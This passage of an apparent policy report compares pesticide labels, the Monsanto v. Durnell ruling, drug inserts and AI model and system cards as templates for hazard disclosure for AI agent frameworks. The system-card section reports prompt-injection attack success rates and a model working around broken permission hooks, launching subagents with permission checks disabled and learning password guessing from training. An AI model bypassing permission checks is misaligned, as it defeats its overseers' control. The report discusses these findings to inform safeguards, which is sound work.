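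In October 2020 the EPA issued new dicamba registrations with further controls, which it expected to prevent the damage. It then received about 3,500 incident reports from the 2021 season, alleging damage to more than a million acres of soybeans that do not tolerate dicamba (EPA 2021). Other reports covered sugar beets, rice, grapes, garden trees and a 160,000-acre wildlife refuge. The agency found "little change in number, severity, or geographic extent" compared with the period before the controls.

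The EPA published this in December 2021 and said that its legal procedures would probably prevent it from fixing the problem before the 2022 season. Yet by March it had approved tighter labels for Minnesota and Iowa, because the manufacturers had asked for them (EPA, 2022). Changing an approved label quickly therefore depended on the manufacturers' cooperation.

A federal court in Arizona ruled against the over-the-top registrations in February 2024, and by 2025 farmers had no approved dicamba to spray over their crops. EPA (2026) then announced a new approval for two growing seasons. It covers three products in 34 states and expires in February 2028. The agency halved the maximum annual dose to one pound per acre and doubled the amount of an additive that reduces evaporation. Among other things, an applicator must also:

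- spray only when the wind is between 3 and 10 mph, and never during a temperature inversion, when still air traps the chemical near the ground
- start at least an hour after sunrise and stop two hours before sunset
- not spray if forecasters expect rain within 48 hours or the soil is saturated
- not spray if the forecast for that day or the next reaches 95°F, and treat only half of the remaining crop if it is between 85°F and 95°F
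- keep the nozzles within two feet of the crop and use coarse droplets
- leave a 240-foot buffer downwind, and not spray at all if sensitive plants are downwind
- complete special training every year and keep records of every application

The Minnesota Department of Agriculture (2026) also requires applicators to check the manufacturer's website for restrictions no more than seven days before spraying.

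### Why the longer labels did not stop the damage

Some users may have broken the rules. In 2019 Arkansas banned dicamba spraying after 25 May, but DTN's *Off-Target, Once Again* (2019) found that injury reports were still reaching the state in late July, which is hard to explain if everyone had stopped spraying in May. Bayer, which makes one of the products, said after the 2021 season that training and the new label had helped the "vast majority" of its users keep the chemical on target.

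The instructions may also be impractical. Each condition is reasonable, but a farmer needs all of them to hold at once, on enough days to spray every field before the weeds grow too tall. A calm morning is too still, a breezy afternoon may be too windy, and a hot spell rules out spraying half the crop. This gives farmers a strong incentive to spray when some conditions aren't met. Ignorance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a garden product, because dicamba applicators must take training, though it's impossible to tell from complaint counts who had read or understood the label.

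Finally, dicamba can drift even when the user does everything right. It can turn into vapour hours or days after spraying, when the weather has changed, so instructions about nozzles or wind speed at the time of spraying cannot fully prevent drift.

The state figures give some support to this last explanation. Indiana's dicamba complaints fell by 58% in 2020, when the state introduced a cut-off date that kept spraying out of the hottest weeks. Complaints about other drift barely changed, so people had not just stopped complaining. The court ruling in the same month as the cut-off may also have reduced spraying, but complaints stayed low in 2021, when the products were legal again.

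Minnesota's record is similar. According to the Minnesota Department of Agriculture's *2026 Dicamba Update* (2026), reports fell from 249 in 2017 to 51 in 2018, after the state tightened the label. They rose to 304 in 2021, then dropped to 32 in 2022, the first season with an earlier cut-off across southern Minnesota and a ban on spraying above 85°F. There were none in 2025, when no over-the-top product was approved. RFD-TV's *Dicamba complaints are down in Minnesota for several possible reasons* reports that the state's soybean growers gave other reasons for the 2022 drop, crediting a late spring and users' better understanding of how the chemical moves.

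Vapour drift is probably the largest part of the problem, but these figures can't fully separate it from the other two explanations. A cut-off date keeps dicamba from being sprayed in hot weather, is much easier to follow and check than a list of weather conditions, and may also reduce the total amount sprayed.

All of this relies on complaints, which are poor data. After the EPA's 2021 report, soybean, cotton and farm groups objected that the agency might have counted some incidents twice and that it was unclear whether anyone had verified their causes (Unglesbee, *EPA Details Dicamba Damage*, 2021). Their concern was reasonable, since for Minnesota in 2021 the EPA counted about 711 incidents, the state 304, and the soybean growers more than 400. Reporting also varies between states, and DTN's *Herbicide Injury on the Rise* (2021) found only 18 complaints in Missouri by mid-July.

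But incomplete data can also understate the damage. In 2020, the EPA estimated that only one in 25 dicamba incidents was reported to it. If that ratio held in 2021, the true number of incidents was nearer 90,000. The objection makes the size of the damage very uncertain, but it doesn't explain away the apparent failure of the 2020 controls, since nobody has shown that reporting improved just as they took effect.

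An agent framework could easily end up with a label like this. Its maker might tell the bookkeeper to check every incoming email for hidden commands before the agent reads it. The instruction would be correct, but the bookkeeper would soon stop following it, and the maker could then blame the bookkeeper for any resulting harm. A default that stops the agent from emailing new addresses is closer to Indiana's cut-off date, because it works without constant vigilance and an auditor can check it in a minute.

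### *Monsanto v. Durnell*: approval as a shield

Prior approval also changes who pays when a warning is missing. John Durnell used Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri, arguing that the label should have warned that glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, could cause cancer. A jury awarded $1.25 million for the failure to warn. The jury rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, as the Federalist Society notes.

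Scientists and regulators disagree about whether that warning would be true. The EPA has concluded since 1991 that glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified glyphosate as a probable carcinogen in 2015. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's latest decision on glyphosate.

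On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion runs as follows:

1. FIFRA forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.
2. A duty to warn that a jury enforces by awarding damages counts as a state requirement. Both sides accepted this.
3. The EPA approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label. That label is therefore a federal requirement.
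4. Durnell's claim would have required an extra warning, so FIFRA bars it.

The majority relied on a 2008 decision that treated federal approval of medical devices in the same way, under a nearly identical clause.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, rejected step 3. They took the federal requirement to be FIFRA's general ban on selling a "misbranded" pesticide, which includes one that lacks a necessary warning. In their view, Missouri law demands the same thing and so adds no further requirement. They also pointed to a FIFRA clause that makes registration initial evidence that the label complies, but not a defence to a charge of misbranding.

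Their best example is another Roundup product. In 1999 the EPA approved its label, then found that the container could leak onto people who followed the directions. It fined Monsanto for misbranding, although Monsanto had used the approved text. The fine is hard to reconcile with the majority's holding that an approved label is misbranded only if the maker departs from it. The government's lawyers told the Court that the EPA does not bring such cases.

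The majority's stronger argument is that it would be unfair to make a company pay damages for using wording that the government ordered it to use. Jackson replied that Monsanto could have added a warning. The EPA had at least six times let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings as minor changes, without prior approval. One of those manufacturers was a subsidiary of Bayer, Monsanto's parent company.

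### What the ruling does to the incentive to warn

According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Monsanto has settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims over the missing warning for about $11 billion, and some 65,000 more were pending in state courts. Monsanto also phased out glyphosate in its residential Roundup products, probably because of the litigation, though the label stayed the same.

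After *Durnell*, a manufacturer that finds evidence of a long-term hazard must still report it to the EPA or face civil and criminal penalties. But it has much less reason to look for such evidence or to propose a new warning, which could reduce sales. Jackson's dissent stressed that lawsuits push manufacturers to keep up with the injuries their products cause. The EPA must now supply most of that pressure. Durnell's lawyer doubted that it could, telling the Court that the FDA gets more rigorous data and makes more label changes than the EPA does, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court split over Roundup cancer warning lawsuit* (2026) reports.

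The ruling also has a benefit. Fear of lawsuits gives chemical makers a reason to pad their safety data sheets, but a pesticide maker with an approved label no longer has that reason to pad the label. Juries also can no longer force the maker to add a warning that most regulators consider false.

Injured users still have some options, such as suing over a product's design, though Durnell's own jury rejected that claim. In October 2026 a Missouri jury cleared Monsanto in the first Roundup trial since the ruling, according to Law360's *Monsanto Cleared In Latest Roundup Trial After $90M Ask*. States can ban a pesticide such as Roundup outright, but they cannot require an additional sentence on its label.

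Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. The Regulatory Review describes the decision as a narrow reading of one clause in one statute. Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies to use the decision wherever a law combines federal approval with a similar clause. The majority listed several such laws, although federal approval gives makers of brand-name drugs much weaker protection.

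Approval alone would not shield the maker of an agent framework from lawsuits, because the protection in *Durnell* comes from FIFRA's uniformity clause. Legislators who wanted official approval of hazard sheets could leave such a clause out. Or they could include one but limit its protection to hazards that the maker had tested for and fully reported, so that a company that never tested for a hazard would remain liable for it.

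## Prescription drug inserts: measured side effects and a duty to update

A prescription drug insert tells doctors and pharmacists what a drug is for, how to use it and what harm it can do. In the United States the maker drafts the insert and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text before the drug goes on sale, much as the EPA does for pesticide labels. But an insert also reports how often each side effect occurred in trials, usually next to the rate among people who did not take the drug, and the maker has to revise it as new evidence comes in.

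### What the insert must contain

FDA's *Requirements on content and format of labeling* (2006) set the present format. An insert opens with Highlights, a summary that normally has to fit on half a page, followed by a table of contents and 17 numbered sections. eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, part of the government's online edition of current regulations, fixes their order. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gives detailed rules for each part, and the table covers the parts most relevant to harm.

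| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Risks that may lead to death or serious injury, if FDA requires a box; at most 20 lines in Highlights |
| 1. Indications and usage | Uses that well-controlled studies support |
| 4. Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
| 5. Warnings and precautions | Serious reactions, how to prevent them and what to do if they occur |
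| 6. Adverse reactions | Rates from trials, and a separate list of reactions that people reported after the drug went on sale |
| 7. Drug interactions | Harmful combinations, observed or predicted, with practical instructions |
| 14. Clinical studies | Design, participants and results of the main trials |

Several of these rules address weaknesses of safety data sheets. If a drug has no known contraindications, the maker must write "None" and may not list theoretical ones, such as an allergy that nobody has observed. If there are no human data on use in pregnancy, the maker must state that too. Readers can therefore distinguish hazards that researchers looked for and did not find from hazards that nobody studied.

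The Highlights section also lists recent major changes by section and date, and each stays there for at least a year. A doctor who has prescribed the drug for a decade can see what is new without rereading the whole insert.

### How an insert reports a side effect

The insert for Chantix, Pfizer's brand of the anti-smoking drug varenicline, shows how the rates work. It pools 12-week trials in which smokers received a fixed dose or a placebo:

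| | 0.5 mg twice a day | 1 mg twice a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 821 | 805 |
| Nausea | 16% | 30% | 10% |
| Headache | 19% | 15% | 13% |

At the full dose, 30% of participants had nausea, compared with 10% of those on placebo. The drug therefore accounts for about 20 percentage points, or one extra case for every five people treated. Headache affected 15% at the full dose and 13% on placebo, a difference of only about 2 points. The rate was higher at the lower dose, at 19%, but this is probably chance, since that group had 129 people and only about 25 of them had headaches. Readers can judge this for themselves because the insert gives the size of each group.

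The side effect rates on a drug insert apply only to people like those in the trials. The trials of Chantix before its approval did not include people with serious psychiatric illness, so they could not show how the drug affected such patients. After Chantix went on sale, reports of depression and suicidal behaviour began to come in.

Drug inserts list reports like these separately because they can't be turned into rates. Nobody knows how many people had the same reaction and never reported it. Agent disclosures will likewise need to separate the failures that users report from those that testers count.

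### Keeping the insert up to date

Trials with a few thousand participants can easily miss a rare reaction. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 32% of FDA-approved drugs turned out to have a safety problem after they went on sale.

A drug's maker must report serious and unexpected reactions to FDA within 15 days of learning of them. It must also summarise significant new safety information in an annual report, along with what it has done or plans to do in response, according to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. The insert's Highlights section lists contact details doctors can use to report reactions to the maker or to FDA.

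The maker must add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a significant hazard. Proof is not necessary. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sorts changes by how much review they need:

- Major changes need FDA's approval first. They include most changes to the drug's formula and most changes to the insert.
- Moderate changes usually need 30 days' notice. But a maker that has new information can add or strengthen a warning as soon as FDA receives the application.
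- Minor changes, such as editorial corrections, go in the annual report.

A maker can therefore make an insert more cautious immediately, but needs FDA's permission to make it less cautious. FDA can still reject the new warning afterwards. FDA (2008) limited these immediate changes to newly acquired information with sufficient evidence that the drug causes the harm, which keeps makers from adding warnings just to protect themselves.

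The fast route excludes almost all changes to Highlights, the summary busy doctors are most likely to read. Those changes need prior approval, so a new warning can appear in the full text while the summary stays the same.

Drug makers submit the insert's text in a machine-readable format called Structured Product Labeling, according to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*. Each section carries a code, so a pharmacy's software can find the contraindications of any drug without interpreting the layout. The National Library of Medicine publishes the files online.

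The FDA has the most influence before it approves a drug, because a company can't sell the drug without approval. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a drug is on the market. Lawsuits partly make up for this, but they mostly put pressure on the makers of brand-name drugs.

### Brand-name and generic makers

Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The clinician had used IV push, which carries a higher risk that the drug will enter an artery. The insert warned about injection into an artery but did not rule out IV push. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable because the FDA had approved the text.

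In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval, so federal law did not prevent it from meeting its duty under state law. A drug maker can escape liability if there is clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. Pesticide makers have much better protection after *Monsanto v. Durnell*.

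Gladys Mensing took a generic version of metoclopramide, a stomach drug, and developed a severe movement disorder. A generic drug's insert has to match the brand-name one, so its maker could not add a warning on its own. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled 5–4 that Mensing therefore could not sue the generic maker for failing to warn. Under *Levine*, she could have sued if the pharmacist had dispensed the brand-name drug, and Justice Clarence Thomas conceded in the majority opinion that this difference would make little sense to the injured patients.

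After *Levine*, a brand-name maker has a strong reason to follow reports of harm and act on them, and some reason to add too many warnings. A generic maker still has to report problems to FDA, but has much less to lose if the insert falls out of date. This matters because generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, and the brand-name maker may have stopped selling the drug.

In 2013, FDA proposed a fix that, according to the Federal Register, would have let generic makers distribute a revised insert while the agency reviewed the change. The drawback was that two versions of the same drug could have carried different warnings for a while. FDA withdrew the proposal in 2018.

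Companies often repackage an open-source framework and sell it under their own name. If they had to copy the original hazard sheet word for word, they would be in the same position as generic drug makers. The rules should therefore let them add hazards to the sheet and make it their duty to do so.

### Whether warnings change prescribing

The average effect of a new warning seems to be small. Morrow and colleagues selected 24 of 128 safety advisories that suited a controlled comparison, issued in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US. For each, they used two years of prescribing data to predict the next eleven months and measured how far actual prescribing departed from the prediction. They subtracted the change in a control, usually a country that had not issued the advisory.

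After the 20 advisories without dosing advice, use of the drugs fell by 5.8% on average (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). The effect varied widely between drugs. The amount prescribed is also a crude measure of a warning's effect, because some warnings are meant to get doctors to monitor patients rather than prescribe less.

It is less clear whether specific instructions work better. Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK*, found that prescribing changed by 34% when regulators restricted a drug's uses, but by 11% when they only asked doctors to be aware of a risk. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing*, a Scottish study of people with dementia, found much stronger evidence for the effect of a 2004 warning than of a 2009 one. It suggests that clearly specified actions make a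 difference. Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between advisories with and without explicit prescribing advice. Their study is less exposed to publication bias, but its 20 advisories may be too few to detect a difference.

The kind of action recommended probably matters more. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes* summarises a review by Dusetzina and colleagues of 49 studies of FDA warnings. Recommendations for extra tests had minimal or temporary effects. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together worked, though often only months or years later.

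Studies of boxed warnings, the strongest that FDA can require, found a similar pattern. *FDA drug prescribing warnings* (Wagner, Chan and colleagues, 2006) examined insurance claims for 929,958 people. Doctors almost never prescribed the forbidden drug combinations it covered, but when a warning called for a laboratory test before treatment, 49.6% of patients started the drug without one.

*Prescriber Compliance With Black Box Warnings in Older Adult Patients* (2009) found an even wider gap among 58,190 patients in New Jersey. Compliance was 85% to 90% for the two drugs whose boxes warned against use in patients with another disease, and 0.7% to 25% for the six whose boxes called for laboratory tests.

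Those figures exaggerate the difference. Many laboratory tests never appeared in the billing records, so the 0.7% is hard to believe. And most patients don't have the disease named in the warning, so a doctor who never read the box would still comply most of the time, whereas complying with a warning that requires a test always takes an extra step.

*Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* reports much worse compliance, classing 54% of 1.6 million American prescriptions as contraindicated. The researchers matched survey data on patients' conditions against a drug database that probably counts as contraindications many cautions a doctor could reasonably override. Measured compliance therefore depends heavily on what counts as a violation.

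A warning can also put people off a drug that would have helped them. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* reports that varenicline use fell 38% in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, after the FDA warned about psychiatric effects. The FDA added a boxed warning in 2009 and removed it in 2016, after a trial with about 8,000 smokers, half with a psychiatric condition, found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects. Because smoking is so dangerous, the warning may well have done more harm than good.

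### The dispute over antidepressants

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether FDA's warning on antidepressants did the same. FDA had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, and none died by suicide. According to The Hospitalist, FDA issued an advisory in October 2003, added a boxed warning for under-18s in January 2005, and extended it to young adults in May 2007. The warnings were meant to make doctors monitor these patients more closely.

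In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Lu and colleagues compared trends before and after the warnings in 11 American health plans. By the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower than the earlier trend predicted. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22% higher, and completed suicides did not change.

Barber and colleagues replied in the same journal that such poisonings are a poor proxy for suicide attempts, and that national data on self-harm showed no comparable rise. In the UK, prescribing to under-18s also fell sharply after regulators issued warnings in 2003. Wheeler and colleagues reported in 2008 that neither suicides nor hospital admissions for self-harm had gone up.

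Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues then reviewed the literature in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings* (2024). From the 34 studies they found, they kept the 11 whose designs best guarded against bias. HealthDay's *Antidepressant warnings had unintended impact on youth mental health* (2024) reports that mental health care fell significantly after the warnings. Some of the studies also found more poisonings and suicides. Soumerai concluded that keeping the warnings may do more harm than good. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the 2014 study and the review, so the review is less independent than it may seem.

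The fall in treatment is well supported. The claim that this fall led to more suicides is much weaker, because it rests on time trends and a disputed proxy, and many other things affect young people's mental health. There is also little evidence that the warning achieved its purpose. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the reviewers found only one study of whether doctors monitored patients more closely.

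The argument over antidepressant warnings continues. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) concludes that antidepressants seem to protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicide in younger people. This is compatible with FDA's trial results, which concerned suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The paper also points out that the US health secretary wrongly told Congress that the boxed warning warns of "homicidal behavior". In the same month, the UK regulator, MHRA (2026), announced new and updated patient information for antidepressants.

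A hazard sheet for agent frameworks could have similar unintended effects. An alarming warning about one framework might lead a firm to choose a competing framework with no sheet, or to do the job by hand and make more errors. Including a comparison rate helps, as the placebo column does for Chantix.

### Drug-style labels for AI

Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University have proposed that AI systems in health care carry labels modelled on drug inserts. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Ghassemi says a label should state the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. It would include when and where the training data came from, because a model trained in one place often performs worse in another. It would also list completed studies, potential side effects, and approved and unapproved uses.

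Ghassemi's example is a model that reads a patient's notes and suggests billing codes. The developer could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. A hospital could use the model to decide which patients to refer to a specialist, but nobody has evaluated it for that, so the label would list this as an unapproved use.

Developers and deployers would write the first version, and someone would validate the claims before the system reached patients. Ghassemi suggests that several US health agencies could be involved. Ghassemi also expects developers to think harder about a limitation while building the system if they know they will have to disclose it. This is plausible, but the interview offers no evidence for it.

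The comparison with drugs is weakest when the product changes. A Chantix tablet bought years after the trials contains the same drug at the same dose, partly because the FDA must approve most changes to the formula, so the 30% nausea rate is still informative. The maker of an AI system may replace the model, rewrite its instructions and add a tool within a week. If a framework is updated weekly and its tests take a month, every published failure rate describes a version about four releases old.

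On the other hand, software is much easier to retest than a drug, since a developer can rerun many automated tests before each release instead of repeating a 12-week trial. The drug rules also let a maker submit a protocol in advance that specifies the tests and pass marks for a certain type of manufacturing change. If FDA approves the protocol, later changes of that type may need less review. In 2022 Congress allowed similar plans for medical devices, including those that use AI. Approving such plans in advance seems a better model for agent frameworks than reviewing every release from scratch.

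A drug also has specific approved uses, whereas people can use an agent framework for almost anything. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's approach fits finished applications best, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause. A framework maker has the same difficulty. It can test a few typical set-ups, such as an agent with read-only access to email, but not every combination of tools a deployer might choose.

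Unlike a drug's side effects, prompt injection attacks can change in response to what is disclosed about them. Attackers can read a hazard sheet, see which attacks the maker tested and try others, so their success rate could rise sharply even if the framework stayed the same.

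## Model cards and system cards: what AI developers report about their models

AI developers already publish documents about the dangers of their models. A model card describes one model's purpose, training data and test results. A system card covers a model and the safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Like safety data sheets, both come from the maker and need no authority's approval. But they have no equivalent of the sheets' sixteen fixed sections, so each developer largely decides what to test and how to report it.

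### From two pages to several hundred

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every published model come with a model card, a page or two on its intended uses, test results and limitations. They also asked developers to break the results down by group, for instance by age and sex, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some people. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs.

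Errors are easy to count for a smile detector, which has one task, but a language model can attempt almost anything, so developers have added more tests. The June 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose author acknowledged skipping some material. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents 28 of these documents as trading cards so that people can compare them, lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

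### Inside one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is a typical recent example. The two names refer to the same model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to vetted users. After a summary, the card has eight main sections:

| Section | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
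| 1. Introduction | 3 | Training data, usage policy, outside testers |
| 2. Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, catastrophic misbehaviour |
| 3. Cyber | 14 | Skill at exploiting software flaws, and safeguards against misuse |
| 4. Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
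| 5. Agentic safety | 13 | Malicious use of agents, prompt injection |
| 6. Alignment assessment | 49 | Lying, cheating on tasks, leaving the sandbox, evading monitors |
| 7. Model welfare assessment | 27 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| 8. Capabilities | 40 | Benchmarks in coding, science, office work and other fields |

Several sections report tests of the model with tools attached. The capability benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent completes a task. The 13 pages on agentic safety are the most useful for someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox.

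Two of the tests in those pages measure how often the model refuses malicious requests from users. In the first, Anthropic gave the model Claude Code's standard tools and made 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the time. In the second, it refused 85.7% of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer. Both tests left out safeguards that Anthropic may add in its products.

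The rest of the section mostly covers prompt injection. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Setting | Attacks | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
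| Coding, tool use and computer use | 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Coding | A program trained on the 40 test scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding | A stronger version of that program | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use | A similar program, 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser | Fixed attacks developed against an older model, 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% |

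Both 0.1% and 57% are accurate prompt injection rates for this model. They differ mainly because the attacker and the task differ, so a single rate on a hazard sheet would be close to meaningless.

Averages over attempts can also mislead. The stronger program had 200 attempts at each coding scenario. The probes cut its success rate per attempt by more than three quarters, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

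Anthropic regards this attacker as much more powerful than a real one, who usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That view is reasonable for a company's private agent but less reassuring for a popular open-source framework with default settings, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it unobserved.

The card also shows how hard it is to know which model a deployer is using. When a classifier suspects a dangerous cyber request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger program, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the attacks sent to Opus 4.8 succeeded.

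### What a deployer of another framework cannot learn

If the bookkeeper's firm ran Fable 5.1 inside OpenClaw instead of one of Anthropic's own products, it couldn't tell from the card whether its rate would be nearer the table's protected or unprotected figure. Anthropic runs the probes in many of its products, and the action classifier is part of the default permission mode in Claude Code. The browser test ran inside Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the card has no results for OpenClaw.

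The alignment section is less tied to Anthropic's products, since it reports tests of the model with a variety of scaffolds. But Anthropic states that the section does not focus on differences caused by product changes or outside safeguards. The firm could therefore learn a lot about the model's tendencies and still not know how they combine with OpenClaw's instructions and memory.

The card also does not list which folders OpenClaw can access, which actions require consent or what the default settings are. Only OpenClaw's maker can supply this information, but the AI Agent Index found few system cards written specifically for agents.

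Some of the card's findings should still interest framework developers. While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic found the model working around broken permission hooks, which are checks that a framework runs before it allows an action. In very rare cases, the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task. Some training environments had also accidentally rewarded guessing passwords, and the behavior spread to other environments. These findings give framework developers good reason to enforce permissions somewhere the model can't change them.

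Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such findings, which make its product look worse. But it ran most of the tests itself, and readers have little chance of spotting a mistake because they don't have access to the runs. Gray Swan, an outside company that carried out several of the prompt injection tests, did have access, which is how it discovered that some results in earlier cards were mislabeled. The model had been allowed to reason before answering in runs marked "without thinking".

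The cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences in the new card's summary of the model's training. The main section headings, from weapons risks to alignment, also stayed the same, which makes it easier to find what has changed.

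### How much developers disclose

The long cards that a few laboratories publish are not typical. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card, but developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

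The same researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads of those models then tended to rise. This is some evidence that people respond to cards, and developers could reasonably conclude that cards are good advertising. The increase does not show that people made safer choices.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index looks at companies instead of individual cards. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main sources of training data. This was the third edition:

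| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big American developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

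The fall since 2024 was probably smaller than it looks. The 2025 edition added companies and changed the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter. In 2024 every company submitted a report for the index, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. New criteria are unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Amazon lost only two points.

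The rise in 2024 is more encouraging. The researchers asked companies for reports, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. Asking every company the same questions and publishing the scores can therefore increase disclosure without a law, although the next edition suggests that the gains may not last.

The index measures whether a company has disclosed something useful, not whether the disclosure is true. It also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This gap affects every benchmark score in a system card, because a model trained on the test questions may do much worse on new ones.

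### The GovAI FactSheet

The closest thing to a trial of a standard form for AI products comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, asks AI vendors to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on matters such as training data, performance and the conditions in which the system works badly. The coalition keeps a registry of completed forms, and a vendor that wants to join must submit one.

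*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied all 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers used a published rubric to score each form from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at describing what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms receiving the top score on that point. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

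More than half of the forms (21) contained no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number that a buyer couldn't interpret, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare two products even when both had scores.

The interviews help to explain this. Vendors saw the form as a chance to stand out, since the coalition's registry works as a marketplace and the form may be the first thing a customer reads. One vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs". In completed forms, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and described a chatbot as "tireless". Some answered the question about performance by reporting how much time their product saved.

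Vendors also had reasons to withhold information. Anything they send to an American public agency may become public under records laws, and several worried that competitors would copy their methods. Others did not have the information because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, whose developers had not told them what was in the training data. The maker of an agent framework that runs on someone else's model is in the same position, so if a form requires it to describe the training data, it will have to guess or leave the answer blank.

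The coalition's own review did little to correct these problems because it mainly checked whether forms were complete, so a vendor could pass by writing something in every box. Early European inspections of safety data sheets, which counted headings, had the same weakness.

Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless think the FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor answers vaguely, for example by writing that people review the system's output for bias, the agency can ask who those people are and what they check. One agency employee said that a vendor had answered more openly because it "felt safe in the relationship". The researchers recommend that the coalition keep the form for early discussions but not certify products based on it alone. They expect agencies will also need independent audits, pilot projects or tests of their own.

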